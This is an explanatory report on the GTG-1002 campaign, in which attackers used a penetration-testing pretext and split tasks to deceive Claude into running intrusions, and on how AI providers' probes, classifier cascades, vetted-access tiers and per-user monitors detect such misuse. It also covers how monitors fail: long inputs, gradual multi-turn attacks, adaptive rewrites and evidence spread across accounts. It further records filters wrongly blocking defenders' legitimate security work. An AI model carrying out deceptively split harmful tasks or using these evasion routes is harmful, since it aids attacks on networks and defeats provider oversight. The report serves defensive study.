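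The first confirmed attack took place in early September at the earliest, counting back Graham's two weeks from mid-September. The accounts may have been active before then, since the two weeks do not cover the testing of the framework or any attack that Anthropic could not confirm. Some of the evidence about who was responsible also points to a longer period. The operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and did not work at weekends or on Chinese national holidays. Investigators would normally need several weeks of activity to recognise such a pattern.

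After the alarm, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations when it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively because the operation had produced an enormous amount of data. If some accounts went unnoticed until the tenth day, the attackers could have kept using them for up to 24 days after the first confirmed activity.

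Banning accounts one by one also warns the attackers that someone is looking for them. Waiting until investigators have found every account would avoid this, but would leave victims exposed in the meantime. Anthropic does not discuss the choice, though its description suggests it did not wait.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the private network had hidden the source of the traffic, that the attackers had split their work into harmless-looking pieces, and that they had deceived the model. Magaziner suggested that requests for help finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That might have caught GTG-1002 sooner, but it would also flag every programmer who asked Claude to check their own code for them. In his written statement, Graham promoted an Anthropic tool that runs this check with a single command.

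Lee considers two weeks fast for such a complex case, but too slow when an AI system can spend that time attacking 30 organisations. His point holds even at the corrected request rate, since in Anthropic's examples Claude gets into a network within hours. He is less convincing when he says the early stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams could not see them. Claude chose the next step and wrote code there, but a network scan has to reach the target's machines, which can record it. The target could see only that an unknown computer was probing its network, while Anthropic could read the instructions behind the scan.

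### Whether each task looked innocent

Anthropic says that each of the subagents' tasks "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Graham was more cautious in his written statement, saying that dividing the work "frequently" makes the parts seem benign. The tasks Anthropic describes fit his claim better.

Most of the early tasks would be hard to distinguish from professional security testing. Many testers write exploits, because a client may not take a weakness seriously until someone demonstrates it. Some of the later tasks are more suspicious on their own. A tester might copy a few records to prove that a database was exposed, but would have little reason to sort a client's data by intelligence value. The attackers may have given these tasks an innocent explanation too, but Anthropic has not published their instructions.

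The documentation is the clearest problem for the claim. Anthropic says Claude produced files covering the services it discovered, the credentials and data it took, the techniques it used and the progress of the whole attack. A subagent that wrote or updated such a file must have had much more than one harmless step in its context. But professional testers write similar reports for clients, so the file might not have exposed the pretext unless it also showed what the attackers planned to do with the data.

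As in the GTG-2002 case, the clearest evidence of an attack probably came late. A monitor that detected the sorting of stolen data would have caught the group only after it had entered a network and begun searching the victim's databases. To stop an intrusion earlier, the monitor would have to compare tasks with one another, because honest security testers also perform them.

Anthropic could make such a comparison because its servers received the tasks of all the subagents, while each subagent received only its own. Its investigators later used this record to reconstruct the phases of the attack, the list of targets and the operators' working hours. As with GTG-2002, the large number of unrelated targets made the pretext implausible.

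The investigators had advantages that a monitor of live traffic lacks. They knew where to look because of an alarm, they had ten days, and they could ask other organisations for information. A monitor would first have to discover that the accounts were connected, which the attackers had tried to prevent by hiding where their traffic came from. So the investigation shows that the combined record was enough to expose the campaign, but not that software could have assembled it in time to protect the victims.

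Anthropic's response suggests it saw the same weakness. It improved its cyber classifiers, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and started developing new ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts.

### What critics said, and how Anthropic replied

The most common complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces. Anthropic published none, and Murray pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

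In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive-security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of Anthropic's report was verifiable. The article noted that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools. It contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which had published indicators for a group it believed was using language models. The GTG-1002 report also lacks a breakdown that Anthropic had included in its August report, which listed the MITRE ATT&CK categories the attacker in the Vietnam case used Claude for.

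Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI laboratories. These statements answer the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, but private sharing does little to help companies outside the agreements find out whether they were victims. Neither man named a recipient that had publicly confirmed Anthropic's account.

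Critics also questioned whether the attack was new. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that defenders faced nothing new, but had much less time to spot an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the attacks looked basic and that the orchestration was the novel part. Anthropic largely agrees. Its report says the group relied on ordinary tools, and Graham testified that it had used no fundamentally new techniques. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much attention to give a faster way of carrying out familiar attacks.

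Doubts about Claude's autonomy are harder to resolve. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the dispute, reports that independent researchers had not found that agents could complete multi-step tasks without human input, or that they automated attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. Murray suspected that the attackers would have needed Claude Code to work more reliably than it usually does. But Anthropic's own account suggests that it was unreliable for the attackers too, and that they managed by checking its results. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack.

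Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results had been. In testimony, Graham added the estimate of a ten-person team and confirmed that people still had to approve the main steps. He did not give error rates, examples of the model's work or a comparison with ordinary tools, so most of Easterly's questions remained unanswered.

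Other critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argued that if criminals were going to use a company's tools, the company might as well boast about it.

Anthropic had something to gain. Its report recommends AI to security teams, who are potential customers, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. LeCun's employer released open models and had an opposing interest. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that attackers had deceived its model and used it to enter government networks, which made the company look worse. These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the whole campaign, but they do not show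 that it judged Claude's autonomy correctly.

The Chinese state hackers used an American company's model even though that company could watch them. Graham said they chose Claude because it was among the best models available, and that relying on it allowed Anthropic to detect them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected the hackers to build something privately, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. The evidence fits Graham's explanation better, since a group that wanted attention would have had little reason to hide its traffic behind a private network and many accounts.

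China rejected the accusation, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the country does not support hacking. Anthropic has publicly based its attribution to the Chinese state on the attackers' working hours, their choice of targets, and similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier state-sponsored groups. Klein said the company had further evidence it could not disclose.

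## The filters and reviews that providers run on live traffic

Logan Graham testified in December 2025 that one of Anthropic's automated systems had flagged the group GTG-1002, but he did not say which system or how it worked. The following month, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind published designs and error rates for filters that check traffic as it arrives. OpenAI has released less detail about its filters, but it has described how it treats accounts it considers risky.

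### One request, layer by layer

If an attacker's agent finds an outdated mail server on a victim's network and asks the model for a program that exploits it, the first obstacle is the model's training to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly.

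The attacker's pretext is meant to deceive the model, so providers add checks that run separately from it. While the model reads the request and writes its answer, a first check that uses little compute scores the exchange. Most traffic scores low and gets no further checks. If the score passes a threshold, a slower and more accurate classifier examines the exchange, and if it also flags the exchange, the provider blocks the reply. Blocking an agent's reply leaves the program on the attacker's machine with no tool call to run, so the loop stops until the attacker or the orchestrator tries again.

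The provider can also use the result to restrict the account. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra declines most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows, and OpenAI's monitors examine more context. The customer can still use Astra for ordinary programming, but an exploit request that might have succeeded from another account fails. *Path to Astra* does not explain how OpenAI decides which accounts are high-risk.

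In the last step, human reviewers may read a flagged exchange and pass it to the threat intelligence team. They see very little of the traffic, so detection depends heavily on the earlier automated checks.

### How a probe scores text

The cheap first check is often a probe. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token internally as long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers carry much of what the model has worked out about the text so far. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

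$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −4 gives 0.02. Developers find the weights by training the probe on exchanges they have labelled harmful or harmless.

Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model can build a probe, because companies that rent it through an API never receive its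 activations.

A probe scores every token, and one suspicious word should not be enough to flag a whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a flag requires sustained evidence.

The labels were also a problem because each one applied to a whole exchange. An exchange that ends in a harmful answer may start with the same harmless sentences as one that doesn't, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

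### What a two-stage cascade costs

Engineers call a cheap check followed by a stronger one a cascade. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both checks were language models, and the first cost about a third as much as the second. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The production version put a probe first and passed on about 5.5%. Counting the smaller classifier as one unit per exchange and the larger as three, 100 exchanges cost:

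| Design | First check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier reads everything | None | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 130 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | Almost 0 | 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 | About 16.5 |

In the middle design, the first check uses 77% of the compute, so sending fewer exchanges to the next check would save little. The researchers had to reduce the compute used by the first check, and replacing it with a probe cut the total about eightfold.

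In a cascade, the second check examines only the traffic that the first one flags, so it cannot catch attacks that the first one misses. If the first check catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first check's threshold low so that it misses fewer attacks, and rely on the second to clear the harmless traffic that the first one flags.

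Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, so combining them caught more attacks. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, and both checks may still flag genuine penetration tests as attacks.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which used two filters. One checked what the user sent, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what content to allow and block. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use.

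The second filter checked replies without their prompts, so it could miss replies whose harm was clear only in context. The 2026 design uses an exchange classifier, which checks each reply together with the preceding conversation. The production version also uses a probe, which passes some exchanges on to the classifier. For those exchanges, it adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's, before either is converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

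In December 2025, Anthropic tested the production version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without changing customers' replies. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. The original system refused 0.38%, but when the researchers rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is probably smaller than the sevenfold drop from 0.38% suggests. Their two-classifier cascade refused 0.036%, slightly less than the production version, but it uses much more compute.

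Anthropic tested the system by having outside testers try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a single method drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The production version had one in 198,000, where the older rate would have produced between three and four. The result is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show how much safer the new system is.

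These results don't measure how well the classifiers detect cyberattacks. Thousands of professionals have good reason to ask for exploits, whereas few customers have good reason to ask for a detailed weapons recipe. The researchers also did not report a test on agent transcripts. They cut the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, which a coding agent can exceed in minutes by reading a few large files.

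### Google's probes and the problem of length

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber misuse. They used mostly short requests, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on harmful requests that came with ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole input. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, the average barely changes, and this probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks. A probe that takes the highest score anywhere in the input avoids this problem, but it can wrongly flag a long harmless input, which has many chances to produce one high score. Google's researchers selected a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and learns how much weight to give each token within those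 ten. The table compares these three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers asked to classify each input.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the overall average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Probe using the highest single scores | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
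| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe handles long inputs well but does much worse on conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, where it missed more than a quarter of the attacks. An attacker's session with an agent is often long and turns malicious gradually. Even this test was fairly easy, because its artificial conversations eventually became explicitly malicious, whereas GTG-1002's operators tried to keep each task looking innocent throughout.

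The probe also missed 42.46% of the prompts that an automated attacker had rewritten to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks, and suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users.

The researchers combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends all other requests to Flash to classify. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

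Google's study covers only the model's input and does not test whether a probe could raise a flag partway through an agent's run. The restriction to input may matter less in practice, because an agent resends its history, so the model's last action is part of the next input. A probe could then catch a harmful action one step late. That might be soon enough to interrupt a break-in, but it would be too late if the action sent out the stolen files.

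### Reviewing large volumes after the fact

Unlike a live filter, which has seconds to judge one exchange, an offline review can spend hours comparing thousands. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, the offline review tool that later led it to a Russian-speaking malware developer. Claude first summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies the user. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude gives each cluster a title and description, again without private details. Clio drops clusters that draw on too few people and arranges the others into broader categories. An analyst can then see, without reading any of their messages, that many users are asking about a certain kind of code.

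The malware case suggests that Anthropic's investigators can trace a pattern back to an account when they need to. But clustering is best at showing what many people do. A lone attacker with an unusual project may not form a cluster, and one whose work looks like ordinary programming may be placed in a large cluster of programmers.

In early 2025 Anthropic described a second method, hierarchical summarisation, which it had developed to monitor Claude's use of a computer's mouse and keyboard. The first pass summarises each interaction, and the next combines those summaries to describe what the user is doing overall. A reviewer can then spot a harmful scheme even if each action looks harmless on its own. The method also suits coding agents, because nobody could read the thousands of requests that GTG-1002 sent at its peak. However, later passes cannot recover important details that the first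 summary leaves out, such as whose network was scanned.

By late 2026 the providers were bringing this wider view closer to live traffic. OpenAI says in the card for Astra that it assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level", because a user can combine permissible steps from several sessions, accounts and products into an attack. *Path to Astra* reports that its safeguards have become better at using context from more than one conversation, and Anthropic now keeps traffic to its strongest models for long enough to do something similar. Neither company has published what share of attacks these cross-conversation monitors catch. The best public evidence on them comes from experiments covered later in the report.

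### Anthropic's cyber blocks and who can lift them

Anthropic began blocking cyber requests in real time with Claude Opus 4.7, on April 16, 2026. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, classifiers scan each request before the model can respond. Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme for verified users, divides the blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic does not lift these blocks for anyone. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, can be used for defence, and verified customers can get permission for it.

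Both of Anthropic's 2025 cases involved work from each category. For example, GTG-2002's mass theft of data would now fall under the first, and GTG-1002's exploits would fall under the second. Claiming to be a penetration tester should no longer be enough to get help with work in the second category, provided that the classifier recognises that the request belongs there.

The programme first offered a single level of access, which was free. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has set out three:

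| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | Up to 25 | None |

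No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a business registration number. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This confirmation is some evidence that the targets consent, but it comes only from the applicant. Testing for clients needs a separate approval, and under the managed-service option the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

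Many of the rules are meant to stop other people from using verified accounts. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, that tier no longer allows long-lived keys. The two higher tiers already require organisations to disable API keys.

### OpenAI's safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2

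GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. OpenAI launched Trusted Access alongside it, and announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 14, 2026) that it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which appear from the name to be probes.

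Astra reached the next level, "Critical", which OpenAI uses for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For Astra, OpenAI concentrated on stronger refusals and on using context from across conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that another monitor covers all of Astra's work with tools outside the company. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions for steps that nobody authorised. OpenAI built it mainly to catch a model misbehaving on its own, but it also affects users. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review a suspicious action before the task continues, while through the API the task stops.

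OpenAI now runs its vetted access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Daybreak Red covers advanced testing. Some filters stay in place even under Red. Approval takes effect only after an administrator switches it on, and in the Codex app each user must then turn on a setting that is off by default. A verified tester's ordinary requests therefore still go through the standard safeguards.

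OpenAI has tightened the terms as its models have improved. According to OpenAI, by late November 2026 Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra it did so only in organisations that also had Red. Blue made no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on November 17, and users needed Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI announced on November 5, required a further approval.

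OpenAI does not accept applications for Red from individuals, though it has made a few exceptions. An independent researcher with Blue therefore usually faces the same filters on the newest Astra as an unverified member of the public. The rule keeps the most capable model away from anyone who obtained Blue by deception, but it also excludes many of the freelance researchers who report flaws to software makers.

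### Defenders whom the filters block

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The new filter blocked the request. When AppSec Santa was studying a worm that stole login tokens from users of Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's filter also blocked a question about which files the worm searched and where it sent what it found. An investigator needs those answers to clean an infected machine, but they would also help someone copy the worm.

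These two accounts cannot show how often such blocks happen, but Google's test gives some idea. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and 6.71% of harmless security requests chosen to resemble attacks. This gap was partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as false alarms on these security requests when they set the threshold. They explain that flagging the occasional security question is acceptable, while flagging ordinary users almost never is. That is sensible for Google as a whole, because it has far more ordinary users, but it means that people who defend networks are wrongly flagged more often.

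Even a low error rate can often interrupt an agent, because one job may take hundreds of exchanges. In Anthropic's trial on weapons questions, the filter wrongly refused 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, a person asking a few questions a day would rarely be wrongly refused, but an agent that needed 300 exchanges to finish a job would be wrongly refused at least once in about 14% of jobs, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since most jobs contain nothing suspicious and a few contain a lot, so the interruptions would fall mainly on security work.

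OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their filters can block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", a warning that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI said the filters might stop long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security, and promised to keep adjusting them. Anthropic tells even its verified customers to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows.

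Both companies mainly address this problem with vetted access, and OpenAI has some evidence that it helps. In OpenAI's own tests, Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate on tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But vetting works best for organisations that apply before they need it. A small company that discovers a worm may not be able to wait two days for Defense Access, while an attacker blocked by the filter can immediately switch to a less restricted model.

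### The privacy objection

Security staff who use vetted access also give up some confidentiality. Their prompts can contain unfixed flaws, a client's network layout or passwords recovered during a test. Anyone who obtained those records could use them to break into the client. Yet Anthropic normally requires participants in its programme to let it retain their data and, by default, to let people review the automated flags. A testing firm may have promised its clients that no outsider would see such material.

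Anthropic replies that it needs the data to monitor cyber misuse, but it makes exceptions. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for its strongest models can join without retention for their internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval. It requires a system called Private Safety Processing for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without retention.

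The objection is weaker for live filters. A provider can score a request with a probe and keep only the verdict, so it doesn't have to store a client's secrets where someone could steal them. But a provider that keeps only verdicts cannot later compare conversations across days and victims, the way Anthropic's investigators did with GTG-1002.

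## Experiments on harmful tasks split into steps within one account

The gradual attacks in Google's test of its probes all ended with openly malicious requests. An attacker who splits up a harmful task carefully never has to make such a request. Since 2025, researchers have built tests for this harder case, in which one user spreads the task over many requests.

Pramod and colleagues define decomposition formally. A user with a harmful goal *h* sends *k* requests, *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>k</sub>, such that

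$$q_1 \cup q_2 \cup \dots \cup q_k \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single request does.

A monitor that scores each request separately must give identical requests identical scores, so it can't distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user who sends the same request. A shopkeeper trying to work out which customers are baking a birthday cake would have the same problem if they saw only one item at a time and never who was buying it. Flour, eggs and candles all have other uses, so the shopkeeper could only flag every egg or none, and getting better at judging eggs would not help. They would need to see the whole basket, or a week of receipts if the baker bought one item a day.

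A single request usually reveals a little about whether a user is an attacker, and weak clues add up. Suppose ten users in a million are attackers, and one user sends a series of requests, each of a kind twice as common among attackers as among other users. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 50,000. After ten it is about 1%, and after twenty it is 91%. This calculation wrongly assumes that the clues are independent, when a genuine penetration tester also sends one suspicious request after another. But it shows why a monitor that tracks a user's earlier requests can outperform one that doesn't, even if both are equally inaccurate on single requests.

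### Scoring one request at a time

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder split requests are to detect than jailbreaks. The imagined attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers those, and the weak model works out the final answer.

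The original question tests the method only if the strong model refuses it and the weak model cannot answer it alone. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice questions. They kept those that Claude refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several capable models answered the same way. About 1% passed, 50 in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked them directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 45%, and to 51% after the researchers trained the weak model to split them better. The gain was smaller for the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

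To compare detectors, Brown and colleagues used a measure called AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It also has a simpler meaning. If someone picks one harmful and one harmless item at random, AUC is the probability that the detector gives the harmful one the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

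A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the harmful item higher scores 1.

The researchers first tested an unmodified version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's publicly available classifier. They then trained it on a fifth of the examples, which came from the same attacks used in the test.

| Llama Guard 3 | AUC on split requests | AUC on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
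| After training on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Even after training, the classifier ranked about one pair in four wrongly when the attacker had split the task. A provider would rarely have such well-matched training examples, so this classifier would probably score below 0.76 in practice.

The test was in one respect harder than classifying ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests were pieces of questions on related hazardous subjects that the models were willing to answer. The classifier had to distinguish pieces of a forbidden question from pieces of a permitted one, rather than from requests for recipes or holiday plans. For cybersecurity, though, this harder comparison is the relevant one, because a provider has to distinguish attackers from professional testers.

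### A record of each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful requests. An attacker can evade the obvious method, which is to show a classifier the user's latest requests, by sending enough harmless requests between the harmful ones. The classifier can read only a limited amount at once, so the earlier harmful requests are left out.

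The proposed alternative is a buffer that holds up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in a user's history. The trained Llama Guard scores each request for suspiciousness. Once the buffer is full, a high-scoring request replaces the least suspicious one in it. A model then reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the provider denies the user's further requests.

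As a rough illustration of the advantage, suppose a user has sent 400 requests, 40 of them part of an attack. The latest 30 requests would contain about three from the attack. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.76, the 30 highest-scoring requests would contain about eleven. But if only four of the 400 requests belonged to the attack, the buffer would contain about one of them, too few to reveal a pattern.

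The buffer helped Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, more than it helped the trained Llama Guard. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard. Llama Guard is normally used to label a single exchange, whereas finding a common purpose in 30 requests takes some reasoning. The buffer needs little storage and only one extra call to a model.

Brown and colleagues report that mixing in harmless requests could greatly increase false alarms for every classifier they tried. With thresholds set to reach 90% recall, 81% to 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong, in mixtures where anywhere from one request in ten to one in 4,000 was harmful. Scoring each request on its own was much worse, with 98.5% of flags wrong when one request in 100 was harmful.

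This comparison may overstate how well the buffer works. The histories in the researchers' main experiment contained at most 400 requests. If they used the same histories here, most "harmful" users in the one-in-4,000 mixture would have sent no harmful requests, yet the share of correct flags hardly changed. That could happen if harmful users made up roughly a sixth of the sample and the monitor did little better than flagging users at random. The paper does not say what share of the sample was harmful users.

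The buffer also requires the provider to know which requests come from the same person. An attacker can split the evidence across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that compares related requests from separate contexts.

*Magnet* (2026) describes attackers who build up a harmful capability over many separate sessions. It argues that a provider should track what a user has already got the model to produce instead of trying to infer the user's intent. A user who has collected a map of a network, a working exploit and a program for extracting passwords has most of the parts of an intrusion, even if no single request looked alarming. *Magnet* also reports that compressing a user's history along a single dimension can lose the important evidence when someone adds noise. A buffer that ranks every request by one harm score seems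 to have the same weakness.

Tracking capability doesn't solve the problem of dual use, however, since a penetration tester ends up with the same map, exploit and program.

### Rereading the conversation after each step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that rereads the conversation so far whenever something new arrives. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor estimates the probability that the user's requests so far serve a harmful purpose, and stops the task once the estimate passes a threshold.

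Chen and colleagues tested it on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of tasks that they split into steps and had people check. The harmful tasks have between three and thirteen requests, usually about seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. A monitor succeeded if it flagged the task at or before that request. Among the ten models tested as monitors, a small one given worked examples, or told to reason step by step, did better than models built for reasoning and cost a fraction as much. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford later used the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm to build the split tasks in their own benchmark.

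Pramod and colleagues reran the same prompts on newer models. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the plainest prompt caught 94% of harmful tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Adding worked examples had helped in the original study, but it made the prompts unusable with Gemma. The monitor gave its highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless tasks, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the limit. With Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, two of the four prompts with worked examples were usable. A provider that replaces the model behind its monitor would therefore have to test its prompts and thresholds again.

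Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write much more text but did little to improve detection. With Gemma, the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and AUC rose by at most 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it wrote up to 113 times as much, and AUC fell slightly.

The finding that small models can detect these tasks held up better. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 97% of harmful tasks when it ran on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and 88% when it ran on a 2-billion-parameter one.

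Rereading has its own cost. If a conversation has *n* messages of *ℓ* tokens each, a monitor that looks at one message at a time reads *nℓ* tokens in total. One that rereads the conversation after every message reads

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \ell\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

That is 15.5 times as much for 30 messages, about the average in the Oxford team's main set of harmful tasks, and about 500 times as much for an agent session of 1,000 messages. On long sessions, a provider would have to score less often, store intermediate results or carry forward something shorter than the full history.

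*NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, keeps a short record from turn to turn of the sensitive items that have come up in a session and the number of repeated unsafe attempts. In one example, a sensitive item appears in the first turn and the agent makes an ordinary network request in the third. The request breaks no rule, but *NEXUS* flags it because the agent might be sending out the item. In a test of 120 sessions, the system caught every critical turn with the record and none without it.

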